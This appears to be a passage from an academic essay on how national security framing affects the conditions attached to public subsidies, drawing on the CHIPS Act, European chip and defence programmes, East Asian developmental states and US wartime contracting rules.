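# Whether national security framing weakens the conditions attached to public support for strategic industries

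## Conditions on public money and what a security argument could change

Governments usually attach conditions when they pay private firms to build something. A state that gives a semiconductor company a few billion dollars towards a factory may require it to finish on schedule, pay construction workers the going local wage, return part of any windfall and not invest in a rival country. Governments also increasingly describe such factories as vital to national security, and it is unclear whether this changes the conditions they set. Officials who have called a project indispensable may struggle to refuse the company's requests. But the security argument may also persuade legislators to support conditions they would not have accepted for the sake of jobs or growth.

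Industrial policy, meaning public action to change what an economy produces, has come back into favour in much of the world, and rivalry between states is a major reason. Bora, Bulfone and Seidl (2026), in *Doing Industrial Policy in a Geo‐Tech World*, trace the increasingly aggressive American use of trade and industrial policy mainly to the rise of China. They also note that the Japanese governing party's 2020 economic security strategy mentioned China 43 times in 28 pages. They add that researchers have learned much more about why governments intervene than about how. The question of how governments intervene includes the terms they attach to public money.

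### What counts as a condition

The economists Mazzucato and Rodrik (2026), in *Industrial policy with conditionalities*, describe an exchange in which a public agency gives a firm a benefit, such as a grant, loan, contract, tax break or lighter regulation, and the firm changes its behaviour to serve a public objective. Conditionality is the framework that sets out what the firm has agreed to do. The political economists Bulfone, Ergen and Maggor (2025), in *Regulating via Conditionality*, put more weight on discipline, meaning that the state must be able to monitor the firm's compliance and withdraw support if it falls short. Together, these accounts define conditionality as requirements that a firm must meet to get or keep public support, with a way to check compliance and a penalty for failing to comply.

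Mazzucato and Rodrik define conditionality more narrowly than people commonly do. If a government subsidises investment and investment rises, the firm has only done what the money paid for. They count a requirement as a condition only if the firm would otherwise regard it as an extra cost, such as higher wages or a cleaner production process. By that definition, a chip maker that takes a grant to build a factory and then builds it has met no condition. Construction deadlines are a borderline case. They should count, because the state can withhold a payment that depends on a dated milestone. But a programme that kept only its deadlines would retain very little conditionality.

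Eligibility rules raise a similar problem. Mazzucato and Rodrik do not treat a limit on firm size as conditionality, because it does not try to change what firms do. They make an exception where firms change their behaviour in order to qualify. Security programmes often restrict who may apply. A rule that admits only domestic companies mostly selects among applicants, while a rule that makes the winner cancel an expansion abroad changes what the winner does. Counting both as conditions makes security programmes look stricter than they are.

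### How conditions differ

Mazzucato and Rodrik classify conditions along four dimensions. The first is the behaviour the government targets, which may be affordable access to the resulting product, a shift towards goals such as lower emissions, profit sharing, or reinvestment of profits in research and training. The second is how fixed the terms are, since some programmes set the same terms for everybody and others negotiate with each recipient. The third is how the public and the firm share risks and rewards, and the fourth is whether there are measurable criteria and somebody assigned to check them.

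*Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023), the working paper that preceded the article, applied this scheme to a range of programmes. For the partnership between Oxford University and AstraZeneca on a COVID-19 vaccine, it recorded fixed conditions on profit, on who would get doses first and on royalties. For the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 US law that funds semiconductor factories, it recorded a process in which the Department of Commerce refined each proposal with the applicant, and noted that it was still unclear how far the contracts could be amended. It also found that explicit arrangements for sharing rewards were rather rare across its cases. Most civilian programmes lack profit sharing too, so its absence from a security programme is weak evidence that the security framing weakened the conditions.

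Bulfone and colleagues borrow the terms "hard-coded" and "soft-coded" from software to distinguish two kinds of condition. In software, a hard-coded value is written into the source code, while a soft-coded value can be changed without rewriting the code. A hard-coded condition is a fixed requirement that an official can check directly, such as an export quota or a local content share. South Korea's export targets are the classic example. Firms that missed them lost preferential credit, and in some cases the state transferred their assets to competitors. A soft-coded condition is more open-ended. The firm may have to draw up a plan, accept an independent director on its board, recognise collective bargaining or keep disclosing information for purposes the state has yet to specify. For example, US energy officials encouraged applicants for some funds to submit a "community benefits plan" describing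 what workers and neighbours would gain.

Bulfone and colleagues concede that soft-coded conditions are harder to enforce, but argue that they can reach further into a company and suit industries where nobody yet knows what good performance looks like. The two forms are ends of a continuum, and most programmes mix them. The difference matters here because officials who want to relax a wage rate fixed in statute need a new law, or a legal power to set the old one aside, whereas they can let a plan lapse without telling anyone.

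Neither scheme sorts conditions by whom they serve, which is the most important distinction for a claim about security framing. Sorted this way, most conditions fall into four kinds.

Public-interest conditions serve workers, communities, the environment or public safety. The Inflation Reduction Act, the US climate and energy law of 2022, ties the full value of key tax credits to paying prevailing wages. The fine for each underpaid worker is $5,000, or $10,000 if the employer broke the rule deliberately.

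Financial conditions limit profits, dividends or share buybacks, or require firms to share gains or disclose costs. Israel's research grants, one of Mazzucato and Rodrik's cases, require firms to pay royalties to the state once the resulting product makes a profit.

Security conditions keep production, technology or ownership away from rival states. The best-known one is in the CHIPS Act, which bars recipients from any "material expansion" of chip manufacturing capacity in countries of concern. Pamilih singles it out in a Harvard blog post on the taxonomy.

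Delivery conditions cover how a firm performs on the project itself. Italy paid its regional investment subsidies under Law 488 of 1992 in instalments, and the ministry checked whether firms had met their targets.

These kinds of condition sometimes overlap. Israel also requires grant recipients to manufacture in Israel and forbids them to pass the know-how to third parties. A domestic production rule can protect jobs or a supply line, and its text may be identical either way. The sensible test is what the clause forbids. If it bars dealings with a rival or the transfer of technology outside friendly countries, it is a security condition, regardless of how the government justified it.

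### What calling something a security matter does

Security framing means justifying a programme or decision mainly by citing a threat to the nation. International relations scholars call this process securitization, a term unrelated to the financial practice of bundling loans, and have a theory of how it works. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, of the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, developed the theory in the 1990s and set it out with Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

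The theory treats "this is a security matter" as a speech act, an utterance that does something as well as describing something, in the way that saying "I do" at a wedding makes a marriage. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), somebody in authority first declares that a thing with a claim to survival faces an existential threat. If a relevant audience accepts the declaration, extraordinary measures that ordinary procedure would have ruled out become legitimate. Buzan and colleagues call this the move that "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". If the audience is unconvinced, there has only been an attempt. The thing under threat can be a whole economy or a single industry, so the theory can apply to semiconductors.

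The theory gives a reason to expect security framing to weaken the conditions on subsidies, because wage rules, competitive tendering and cost audits are part of the ordinary procedure that an emergency is supposed to override. But there are three difficulties in turning this into a prediction.

Most security-framed subsidies go through an ordinary vote, and a legislature that accepts the threat can write new rules as easily as it can drop old ones. Some later theorists reject the split between normal and exceptional politics on which the 1998 version of securitization theory rests. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, presents Thierry Balzacq's account alongside the original. In his account, acceptance of the threat leads to a "customised policy" to block it, which need not be laxer than what came before.

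It is also unclear whose acceptance counts. The review cites Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair failed to persuade the public but still obtained Parliament's formal agreement. For public money, the audience that matters most is likewise the body that votes the funds, although an agency lawyer deciding whether to invoke an exception may matter as much later.

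The last difficulty is the risk of circular reasoning. Critics say securitization theory gives no clear way to tell when an audience has accepted a threat, and one proposed remedy is to look for a change in policy. But if a suspended rule counts as proof that security framing succeeded, successful framing will always appear to suspend rules. Evidence of the reasons officials gave therefore has to be separate from evidence of the conditions they imposed.

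### Three hypotheses and where to test them

Under the erosion hypothesis, security framing leads governments to attach fewer and weaker conditions to public support. Once officials have declared a project essential to the nation, every requirement looks like a source of delay, and the firm knows that the state will not abandon the project.

By contrast, the strengthening hypothesis holds that a threat gives the state the will and the votes to demand more. Bulfone and colleagues find support for it in the literature on East Asia, where external threats gave states more room to impose conditions tied to location. They also report that most Republicans who voted for the CHIPS Act cited national security, reshoring or Chinese manufacturing dominance. The programme and its conditions might not have existed without the security argument.

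Substitution is the claim that security conditions replace public-interest ones. The political economist Schmitz observes in *Industrial Policy Conditionality* that geopolitical conditions, which govern who may take part and where production and technology may go, often have broader support than social ones. If firms or legislators will accept only a limited number of conditions, the popular ones will crowd out the contested ones. The CHIPS Act offers some evidence of this, since Republicans supported the bill because of China, but their opposition weakened or removed proposed pro-labour conditions. The evidence is ambiguous because the same legislators would presumably have opposed those conditions in a bill unrelated to China.

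Schmitz objects more generally to treating conditionality as a single dial that governments turn up or down, and the objection applies here. Weaker labour standards could be erosion, or substitution if other conditions have replaced them. Stricter rules on China could be substitution or strengthening, depending on whether other conditions were weakened. A stricter programme is also not necessarily better, and Mazzucato and Rodrik warn that a long list of conditions can stifle innovation.

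Conditions can also change at four stages of a programme. At the drafting stage, legislators and agencies write them into laws, calls for applications and individual agreements. At the exception stage, officials use a legal power to contract or subsidise without following a rule that would otherwise apply. At the monitoring stage, reports and audits show whether the firm has complied. If it has not, enforcement can include recovering money already paid, known as clawback, or amending the agreement to excuse the firm. Each hypothesis implies something different at each stage.

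| Stage | Erosion | Strengthening | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Few conditions enter the text, or vague ones | Conditions are more numerous or stricter than in similar civilian programmes | Restrictions on rival states enter while wage, environmental or profit conditions drop out |
| Exception | Officials skip a rule and put nothing in its place | Use of the exception brings extra duties | Officials waive a public-interest rule and add a security one |
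| Monitoring | Officials collect less, or hide it from outside checkers | Officials audit more closely | Audits follow foreign ties and neglect wages or profits |
| Enforcement | Officials forgive breaches | Officials withhold payments or claw money back | Officials punish dealings with a rival and overlook other breaches |

An exception to the rules on public aid can tighten or loosen the conditions attached to it, depending on what is required to qualify. European Union treaties restrict state aid by default, but Important Projects of Common European Interest provide an exception for batteries, hydrogen, microelectronics and similar sectors. Schmitz describes this exception as tightening the terms. Firms and governments must prove that the aid is necessary, proportionate and directed at a common objective, approval routinely takes four to five years, and fourteen of the 27 member states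 have never taken part.

Yet the same projects show that strict written conditions do not guarantee strict treatment in practice. Schmitz reports that some firms now keep their projects slightly under €50 million, the size at which future clawback rules would apply. To get round the delays, Germany's economy ministry let firms start investing at their own risk before approval, which makes it harder to argue that they needed the aid at all. Venugopalan, a former practitioner-in-residence at Harvard, concludes from the Mazzucato and Rodrik cases that conditions work when they are clear and someone can monitor and does enforce them. Firms also have to believe that the state would impose the penalties. A programme's conditions can therefore be strict when drafted, as the strengthening hypothesis predicts, and weak in practice three years later, as the erosion hypothesis predicts.

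### Other things that weaken conditions

If a government calls a subsidy vital to national security and its conditions then weaken, the security argument may have played no part in the change.

Bulfone and colleagues trace the conditions of the Biden years largely to a coalition of unions, progressive Democrats, philanthropic foundations and sympathetic businesses, with fear of China as one force among several. A new administration without that coalition would probably have cut the social conditions however the programmes were justified. The Inflation Reduction Act is a useful comparison because the case for it rested much more on climate and jobs, yet Congress still repealed much of its clean-energy support in 2025. Where a security-framed programme and a civilian one lose the same kinds of conditions under the same president, the change of president explains the loss better than the security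 framing does.

Firms also differ in bargaining power. Bulfone and colleagues argue that the structural power of large, mobile corporations has pushed states towards more generous subsidies with looser terms. Industries that governments call strategic tend to have few companies capable of doing the work, so firms that benefit from a security argument usually also have a strong bargaining position. Leading-edge chips are an extreme case. A state negotiating with one of a handful of possible suppliers would get poor terms even if it never mentioned security. States can also have the stronger position. China in the 2000s extracted local production and technology transfer from foreign multinationals because it controlled access to a market they wanted. Cases where security framing is strong but the state has alternatives to the firm best separate the effect of the framing from that of bargaining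 power.

Urgency is the hardest factor to separate from a security argument, since a threat to the nation is nearly always a reason to hurry. The AstraZeneca vaccine partnership helps because it was about as urgent as public spending gets, yet the threat was a virus rather than a foreign adversary. AstraZeneca accepted a non-profit commitment for the pandemic, the United Kingdom had first claim on the doses, and any later royalties were to go back into medical research. Urgency alone did not remove the conditions from this deal. It was a single deal, though, with a university as licensor and a company that stood to gain in reputation.

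Evidence from Hungary and Serbia points in the opposite direction. Bora and colleagues summarise work by Polyák on "coercive industrial zones", where the authorities systematically suspend labour, environmental and democratic safeguards to fast-track green industrial projects. Polyák attributes the zones to the European Union's hurry to deliver clean technology, firms' wish for less regulatory friction, and autocratic governments' pursuit of geopolitical relevance, which is close to a security motive. Because all three favour weaker safeguards, no one can tell from these cases alone which was responsible.

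## How security arguments helped write conditions into chip and defence subsidies

The best evidence for the strengthening hypothesis concerns the drafting stage. Scholars first made the argument about postwar East Asia. The American chip subsidies of 2022 and two recent European programmes help show whether it also holds for rich countries and which kinds of conditions a threat produces.

### External threat in East Asia

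In the decades after the war, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore subsidised private firms and demanded results in return. Political scientists call them developmental states, whose officials have the ability and business connections to steer economic growth. Doner, Ritchie and Slater (2005) asked in *Systemic Vulnerability and the Origins of Developmental States* why these three countries built such states while Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines did not.

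Their answer is a combination of pressures they call "systemic vulnerability". All three governments feared attack. They also feared popular discontent, so they had to offer ordinary people something of value, mostly rural development and education. None of them had a major export commodity that could pay for both defence and these benefits. A government in that position can hardly afford to give money to firms that waste it. It needs agencies that can monitor firms' performance and credibly promise reciprocity, meaning support in exchange for results.

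The pressure continued as these economies grew. Once they were exporting goods made with cheap labour, they could have cut wages to stay competitive, but rulers feared a backlash. They had to raise productivity and move into more sophisticated products instead, and Doner and colleagues argue that the institutions matured at this stage. Governments in the four Southeast Asian countries faced no comparable threat and rarely ran short of revenue, and they built little beyond property rights and stable prices.

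So a threat can help make a state stricter with the firms it subsidises. The comparison cannot isolate the threat's effect, however, because in all three successes it arrived alongside other pressures, and the theory holds that they worked in combination. The theory also gives a reason to doubt that the same would happen in the United States, which can borrow tens of billions of dollars for chip factories without much strain. A government with that much money can respond to a threat more easily by paying firms and asking for little in return.

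Later events in the region partly answer this point. Bulfone and colleagues cite research by Elizabeth Thurbon, who identifies China's rise as a direct cause of the revival of "financial activism" in South Korea and Taiwan. She uses the term for governments channelling finance into strategic sectors and holding recipients to performance standards. Both countries were well off by then. But Thurbon also stresses that their officials had inherited a way of thinking about development that survived the market reforms of the 1990s. The United States had much less of that to draw on.

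Other research gives external threats a smaller role. Vivek Chibber, whose work Bulfone and colleagues also summarise, compared South Korea with India. India was poor and fought wars with China in 1962 and Pakistan in 1965, yet its industrialists campaigned powerfully against the agencies meant to discipline them, while South Korea's conglomerates supported theirs. Chibber attributes the difference to trade strategy. India sheltered its firms from foreign competition, so they had little pressure to improve, while Korean firms needed the state's help to compete abroad and had to accept its terms.

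Ireland became strict with some firms without facing any military threat. After two publicised cases in which state-backed companies sold out to foreign owners, Irish officials grew preoccupied with fraud and with firms capturing the agencies meant to supervise them. They demanded equity stakes, board seats and immediate results from the domestic firms they supported with venture finance, while asking little of foreign multinationals. Governments can evidently discipline firms without an external threat, and India's experience suggests that a threat does not guarantee they will.

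The East Asian argument is also much more about a state's ability to hold firms to a bargain than about what the bargain contains. Ordinary people benefited largely through public programmes such as schools. The argument does not imply that a threat will lead officials to write wage or community clauses into a subsidy agreement.

### What Congress put in the CHIPS Act

Congress created the American chip incentives in a defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, then amended and funded them through the CHIPS Act of 2022. The 2022 law provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for semiconductor incentives, according to the Commerce Department's CHIPS Program Office (2023).

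Some legislators worried that if the government paid part of the cost of a factory in Arizona, for example, the company would have more cash for a factory in China. Ebrahimi (2023), in *CHIPS China Guardrails*, reports that China hawks in Congress insisted on restrictions for this reason. Their demands led to the two security conditions that the programme calls guardrails.

The first guardrail bars a recipient, for ten years after the award, from any significant transaction that materially expands its chip manufacturing capacity in China or another country of concern. Congress made an exception for plants that make older, "legacy" chips mainly for the local market. Commerce settled the details in a September 2023 rule. As Ebrahimi describes it, a company can keep an existing plant in China as long as it does not significantly renovate it, and can enlarge a legacy plant by up to 10% if the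 plant mainly serves Chinese customers. Commerce measures the change once a year in cleanroom floor space, the area of the dust-free halls where chips are made.

The second requires Commerce to recover the full award if a recipient knowingly conducts joint research with, or licenses technology to, a foreign entity of concern (broadly, an organisation or person tied to one of those countries). This applies only to technologies that raise national security concerns, and Commerce must tell the company beforehand which ones they are.

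Ebrahimi writes that no other chip-producing country had tied subsidies to national security compliance in this way. The fate of a related bill helps to explain why Congress managed it. The bipartisan National Critical Capabilities Defense Act would have let the government block American investments in China that threatened national security, across a range of industries, but business opposition defeated it. Chip companies were more restrained in criticising the guardrails, since they were about to receive $39 billion from Congress. The guardrails also bind only companies that take the money, so a firm that values its Chinese expansion more can decline the grant. The security argument gave legislators a motive to demand restrictions, but they seem to have needed the subsidy to overcome industry opposition.

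Companies then tried to loosen the guardrails during rule-making. Commerce received 27 comments on its draft from firms, trade associations and unions. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, and the Korean industry association that represents Samsung asked it to limit the restrictions on joint research to work with organisations already blacklisted under US export controls. Commerce refused, arguing that a company taking public money should meet a higher standard than export law sets for everyone. It also refused a Korean request to exempt open-source software research.

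Commerce loosened the restrictions in many other ways between the statute and the rule, despite their strong bipartisan support. It removed patent licensing from them because patents are already public. It exempted technology transfers between a company's own affiliates, work in standard-setting bodies and the servicing of equipment that firms had sold to Chinese customers. It clarified that a Chinese citizen lawfully working in the United States was not a foreign entity of concern. Ebrahimi treats most of these changes as removing burdens that neither Congress nor the administration had meant to impose, which seems right. Two other concessions could matter more. Commerce agreed to negotiate each existing plant's baseline capacity, so a company with half-empty plants in China may be able to fill them later without breaching the limit on expansion. It also let recipients keep sharing designs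 with Chinese contractors that manufacture for them.

Congress also wrote other conditions into the law. Commerce must set target dates for each project to begin and finish, and must progressively recover the award, up to its full amount, if the company misses them. It can waive parts of this clawback when the company could not foresee or control the cause of the delay. Applicants must commit to "worker and community investment", including training and programmes to expand employment for economically disadvantaged people, and must have secured commitments from local educational institutions to provide training. Bulfone and colleagues note that Congress applied a prevailing-wage clause to the construction of these factories. Contractors must pay at least the wages paid on similar projects in the area, as determined by the Secretary of Labor under the Davis-Bacon Act, an older law on federally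 funded construction.

### What the Commerce Department added

Commerce put the CHIPS Act into practice with a funding notice on 28 February 2023, *CHIPS Incentives Program* (2023). The notice was issued under the name of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that houses the programme office. It set the terms on which companies could apply, including several conditions for which Commerce cited no section of the Act.

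Commerce decided to pay direct funding, meaning grants and similar awards, as projects reached agreed milestones, and it generally expected to release the money in proportion to private spending. Paying in stages gives the government much more practical leverage than a clawback does, because withholding the next payment is easier than recovering money a company has already spent.

Companies receiving more than $150 million in direct funding also had to accept "upside sharing". Each applicant submitted projected cash flows over the project's lifetime, which Commerce used to decide how large an award the project needed. If the project later earned more than projected, above a threshold set in the award, the company would pay the government part of the excess. These payments could not exceed 75% of the direct funding. A company that built a $10 billion factory with $1 billion of direct funding,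 within the 5 to 15% of capital costs that Commerce expected to cover, would therefore return at most $750 million, however profitable the factory became. Commerce could also waive the requirement in exceptional circumstances, and it expected sharing to be material only when a project significantly beat its projections.

Upside sharing is also useful even if the company never has to pay. A company that wants a large grant has a reason to make its project look unprofitable. Upside sharing discourages this because, with lower projections, the company must start paying sooner.

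The childcare requirement had the same $150 million threshold. Applicants above it had to submit a plan for giving factory and construction workers access to childcare, for example through a nearby centre, subsidies or agreements with existing providers. All applicants had to submit workforce plans covering recruitment, training and retention. Commerce strongly encouraged, but did not require, project labour agreements, in which a builder and unions settle the terms for a whole construction project in advance. Applicants who declined had to submit a plan for preventing labour-related delays by other means. Critics soon argued that such requirements would themselves delay the factories.

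The notice invited applicants to pledge not to buy back their own shares, a practice that raises the value of the remaining shares, for five years. Commerce would also consider their commitments to reinvest in the domestic industry when it judged applications. Bulfone and colleagues report that recipients could not use the award itself for buybacks or dividends. That restriction is weaker than it sounds because a company can spend the grant on the factory and its own cash on shareholders. Legislators had the same worry about spending in China. The pledge would have covered the company's own cash, but it was voluntary.

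| Condition | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year limit on expansion in countries of concern | Security | CHIPS Act; rule of 2023 for the details |
| No joint research or licensing with foreign entities of concern | Security | CHIPS Act; rule of 2023 for the details |
| Target dates, with recovery of the award | Delivery | CHIPS Act; dates set in each award |
| Payment by milestone | Delivery | Funding notice; milestones set in each award |
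| Prevailing wages in construction | Public-interest | Congress, through existing wage law |
| Worker and community investment | Public-interest | CHIPS Act; content settled through plans |
| Childcare plan above $150 million | Public-interest | Funding notice |
| Upside sharing above $150 million | Financial | Funding notice; threshold set in each award |
| Pledge against buybacks | Financial | Funding notice; voluntary |

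The security conditions have the firmest legal basis and the financial conditions the weakest. Commerce reserved the right to change the notice at any time, and NIST later published an amended version. An agency can also drop conditions it added on its own. In 2025 Commerce rewrote Intel's agreement without a new law from Congress.

The childcare requirement comes partly from the statute and partly from Commerce's notice. Congress did not list childcare among the commitments it demanded, but it did require programmes to widen employment for disadvantaged people, and Commerce presented childcare as critical to that aim. Commerce also used a security argument to support public-interest conditions, justifying its workforce demands partly on the ground that a strong workforce strategy was "critical to the economic and national security goals of the CHIPS Act". The argument is reasonable, because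 a factory without enough trained workers does not secure the chip supply, but it works better for training than for, say, affordable housing.

But a security argument could also relax the programme's rules. Congress capped support for a single project at $3 billion, unless the government certified to Congress that the project needed more for national security and the supply of chips. Commerce rejected projects that moved a material amount of production from one American site to another, unless they had a "compelling economic or national security justification". In exceptional cases with a similar justification, it might tell a company early that funding was likely. These exceptions are limited and an official must make a case for each, but they mean that the programme used security both to add conditions for everybody and to loosen limits for the projects it considered most important.

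### Who supplied the votes and who supplied the conditions

The CHIPS Act passed with restrictions on China because of Republican votes, but its social conditions came from the coalition of foundations, progressive Democrats and unions behind Biden's industrial policy. According to Bulfone and colleagues, the Hewlett Foundation has committed $140 million since 2018 to research on alternatives to free-market economics. The Roosevelt Institute, a Hewlett-funded think tank, published papers calling for "corporate guardrails" on public support, meaning conditions in general rather than limits on China. Unions spent millions of dollars on advertising to win over undecided Democrats during the fights over Biden's legislation.

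People close to these groups then joined the administration. Heather Boushey, who co-founded a Hewlett-funded research centre on growth and inequality, joined the Council of Economic Advisers. Jennifer Granholm, a former governor of Michigan with close ties to unions, became energy secretary. Neither ran the chip programme, so their appointments do not explain particular clauses, but they are evidence of the administration's general outlook and help to explain why a department would choose to demand more than the statute required.

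The security advocates who wanted limits on China overlapped with the labour advocates who wanted childcare. Jennifer Harris, who founded Hewlett's initiative and later advised the White House, had started at the State Department, where she was among the first to question American policy towards China. In 2020 she and Jake Sullivan, later Biden's national security adviser, argued in *Foreign Policy* for a return to industrial policy to meet geopolitical challenges. Unions supported measures against moving production abroad, and Ebrahimi reports that Commerce paid special attention to their concerns when it wrote the guardrails. The ten-year limit on expansion in China had support from both security and labour groups, which may be one reason it ended up in the statute.

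Businesses accepted only some conditions. Chip manufacturers were the main supporters of the CHIPS Act, and according to Bulfone and colleagues, parts of industry tolerated some conditionality to get the agenda enacted. Other business groups campaigned against the more progressive elements of Biden's proposals and got many of them removed, including stronger labour conditions.

The Republican votes that the security argument won complicate the strengthening hypothesis, because they made the programme possible but its social terms harder to pass. The administration added some social conditions through the funding notice, which needed no Republican votes, but this made those conditions easier for the next administration to undo.

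### Two European programmes

The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 responded directly to the American law and to growing tension between the United States and China over Taiwan. It is supposed to raise €43 billion, but only €3.3 billion comes from the EU budget, with the rest expected from member states and private investors. The Act lets governments give chip producers targeted subsidies that EU state aid rules would otherwise restrict.

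Bulfone and colleagues find few conditions in the European Chips Act, and almost none on jobs or collective bargaining. When countries jointly subsidise a chip producer, the European Commission can introduce a clawback, similar to American upside sharing, that makes the firm return any extra profits from public funding to the governments that paid. The Commission gains its strongest powers only if it and the member states certify a supply crisis. It can then ask subsidised factories about their production capacity and, if necessary, tell them to put domestic orders for critical products first. Firms that refuse risk fines.

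A company therefore accepts an obligation whose cost depends on a future emergency. This makes sense if the worry is a sudden shortage, since it reserves output for when it is needed. The security argument did produce a condition here, but one that requires little of firms in ordinary years.

Defence subsidies came with stricter terms. The European Defence Fund, approved in 2021, has a little under €8 billion to co-finance military research and development between 2021 and 2027. Companies established outside the EU and associated countries in the European Economic Area can take part only in exceptional cases. No outside country or company may control the intellectual property that results from a funded project, and the Commission can take back the money if a recipient breaches this rule. The US government lobbied against the intellectual property rules but failed to get them withdrawn.

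The ownership rule mostly determines who can apply, so it matters less as a condition. The intellectual property rule limits which partners and buyers recipients can deal with long after they have received the money. This rule is a clear case of a security argument leading to a demanding condition with a penalty attached.

Bulfone and colleagues argue that the difference arose because governments agreed about the threat in defence but not in chips. Russia's aggression near the EU's eastern border, Brexit and doubts about American commitment to NATO persuaded even governments that normally favour open markets and close ties with Washington. Member states disagreed about China, which some saw as a security threat and others mainly as a competitor or an important customer. France supported a "Buy European Act", while Germany was more critical of conditions like those in American law. If this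 explanation is right, declaring a threat does little to get conditions adopted until the governments that must approve them believe in the threat. In the older theory of securitization, too, an audience must accept the claim that a threat exists.

Control over the money may also explain why the Chips Act has weaker conditions than the Defence Fund, though this is hard to separate from member states' disagreement about China. The Defence Fund's money comes from the EU budget, so the Commission can set and enforce the terms. Under the Chips Act, national governments pay most of the subsidy and negotiate with the companies themselves. Those terms can be hard for outsiders to assess, and Germany refused to disclose what it had agreed with Intel. The Commission also has far fewer staff and much less expertise for this work than the US government. The Chips Act might have had weak conditions even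 if every member state had agreed about China.

European unions had a marginal role in shaping EU industrial strategy, and the European Trade Union Confederation urgently appealed for social conditions like those in American climate law. But Bulfone and colleagues point out that many of the American conditions concern protections already well established in Europe. An American official has to put a wage rule into a subsidy agreement to get what a European worker may already have through a sectoral collective agreement. Comparing American subsidy conditions with their absence in Europe therefore exaggerates the difference in how firms treat their workers.

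### Separating the threat from the coalition

A comparison of four programmes suggests that security conditions tend to accompany a widely accepted threat, and social conditions tend to accompany union influence. The CHIPS Act had such a threat behind it and organised labour inside the governing coalition, and it carried both kinds of conditions. The Defence Fund also had the threat behind it but little union influence, and it had strict rules on ownership and technology but few social ones. The Inflation Reduction Act, justified mainly by climate and jobs, had union support and came with prevailing-wage rules and fines. The EU's €672 billion pandemic recovery fund was justified mostly by economic recovery, and unions had little say in it. Its conditions for the firms that would finally receive the money were vague and mainly about preventing fraud.

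That fits the idea that a threat adds security and location conditions, while social conditions depend on who belongs to the coalition. It also fits East Asia, where rulers shared wealth because they feared their own populations as well as their neighbours. But four cases are very few, and Bulfone and colleagues offer theirs as illustrations to prepare for causal research. The recovery fund is a particularly poor test, because the EU gave the money to governments and let them set the terms for companies.

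Location conditions do not depend on a security argument. Under the Inflation Reduction Act, buyers of electric cars could get the tax credit only if final assembly took place in North America, and a large share of the battery minerals had to come from the United States or its trade partners. The United Auto Workers had promoted local content rules in a 2018 policy paper, and a union has its own reasons to want cars built at home. Worries about China also helped persuade reluctant Democrats, so the law was partly motivated by security. But the restrictions that are hard to imagine without a threat are narrower than location rules in general. They forbid a company to do business that would otherwise be legal and profitable, such as research with a Chinese partner or the sale of a patent to an American firm.

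The second half holds up better and provides a test of the substitution hypothesis. If China clauses had crowded out labour clauses, labour should have done much better in a law that depended less on the security argument. The Inflation Reduction Act passed without any Republican votes, but its supporters still needed Joe Manchin, a conservative Democratic senator, who blocked a larger consumer subsidy for cars built by union workers. Congress cut union-friendly terms from both laws, though it had presented only one of them mainly as a security measure.

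## Emergency and security exceptions to contracting rules

Even when a legislature enacts a condition, officials can sometimes exempt a particular firm from it, because many laws let them contract without the usual rules in an emergency or for national security. This is the most direct way for a security argument to weaken conditions, since nobody has to repeal them. American officials have had such powers since before the country entered the Second World War, but most of these powers came with a list of rules that Congress or the president kept in force.

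### Contracting powers in the Second World War

In peacetime the armed services normally bought through advertised bidding. Officials drew up complete specifications, published them, opened the bids and accepted the lowest one from a firm that could do the work. The winner usually had to provide bonds, which guarantee that a third party will pay if the contractor defaults.

The U.S. Congress (1940) relaxed this system on 2 July 1940, shortly after the fall of France and 17 months before Pearl Harbor. It let the Secretary of War build plants and buy munitions "with or without advertising" and pay contractors up to 30% of the price in advance. It also suspended its cost ceilings on individual construction projects for two years.

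Firms that won contracts the government had not advertised still had to obey the Walsh-Healey Act, a 1936 law on wages and hours in government supply contracts. Congress also banned "cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost" contracts, which pay a firm its costs plus a percentage of them. A builder earning 10% makes $1 million if a job costs $10 million and $1.5 million if the cost rises to $15 million, so it gains from waste. Officials could instead pay a fixed fee, set in advance from the estimated cost.

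Congress went much further in the *First War Powers Act, 1941*, eleven days after Pearl Harbor. The president could now authorise any agency involved in the war effort to make and amend contracts "without regard to the provisions of law" on contracting, whenever he thought this would help the war. But Congress repeated the ban on percentage contracts, kept existing laws on profits in force, and required a public record of what agencies did, except where the president thought publication would harm the public interest. Another part of the act barred him from abolishing or breaking up the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal spending for Congress. The contracting powers were to end six months after the war.

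Nine days later, *Executive Order 9001* (Roosevelt, 1941) gave the power to the War and Navy Departments and the Maritime Commission, which built merchant ships. They no longer had to advertise, take competing bids or ask for bonds. They could also amend a contract without getting anything in return and release a firm from damages it already owed. This last power matters as much as the others because it let an agency forgive a breach after the contract was made.

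The order also set many conditions that agencies could not waive. Four labour laws still applied, including the prevailing-wage rule for construction. Roosevelt treated every contract as containing a ban on discrimination by race, creed, colour or national origin, which also bound subcontractors. Where Congress had set no lower limit, a fixed fee could not exceed 7% of the estimated cost. Agencies had to report their contracts to the president at least quarterly, with secret ones in a separate report. *Acquisition in World War II*, by Bokel and Clark, makes the order sound much looser than it was by saying that it banned only percentage contracts.

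In April 1939 Congress allowed the Navy to sign fixed-fee contracts for overseas bases without advertising, and the Navy awarded the first, for air bases in the Pacific, that August. The Naval Historical Center's *Building the Navy's Bases in World War II* estimates that ordinary bidding would have taken at least a year. Fees on 416 of these contracts averaged only 2.84% of estimated cost. But the original estimates became almost meaningless. A Pacific contract that began at about $31 million in 1940 had passed $340 million when the Navy ended it in 1943, and one in Alaska grew from under $13 million to more than $117 million.

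Most of this growth came from work the Navy added rather than from a firm overspending on a fixed task. The Navy argued that a contractor already on site could do the extra work more cheaply than a newcomer. This is plausible for a remote island, but it was hard to check without rival bids. The low fees do not prove the work was good value either, because a small percentage of an inflated cost can still be a bad deal for the public. Congress later dealt with excessive profits separately, through the profit renegotiation that began in 1942.

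### How emergency powers became permanent

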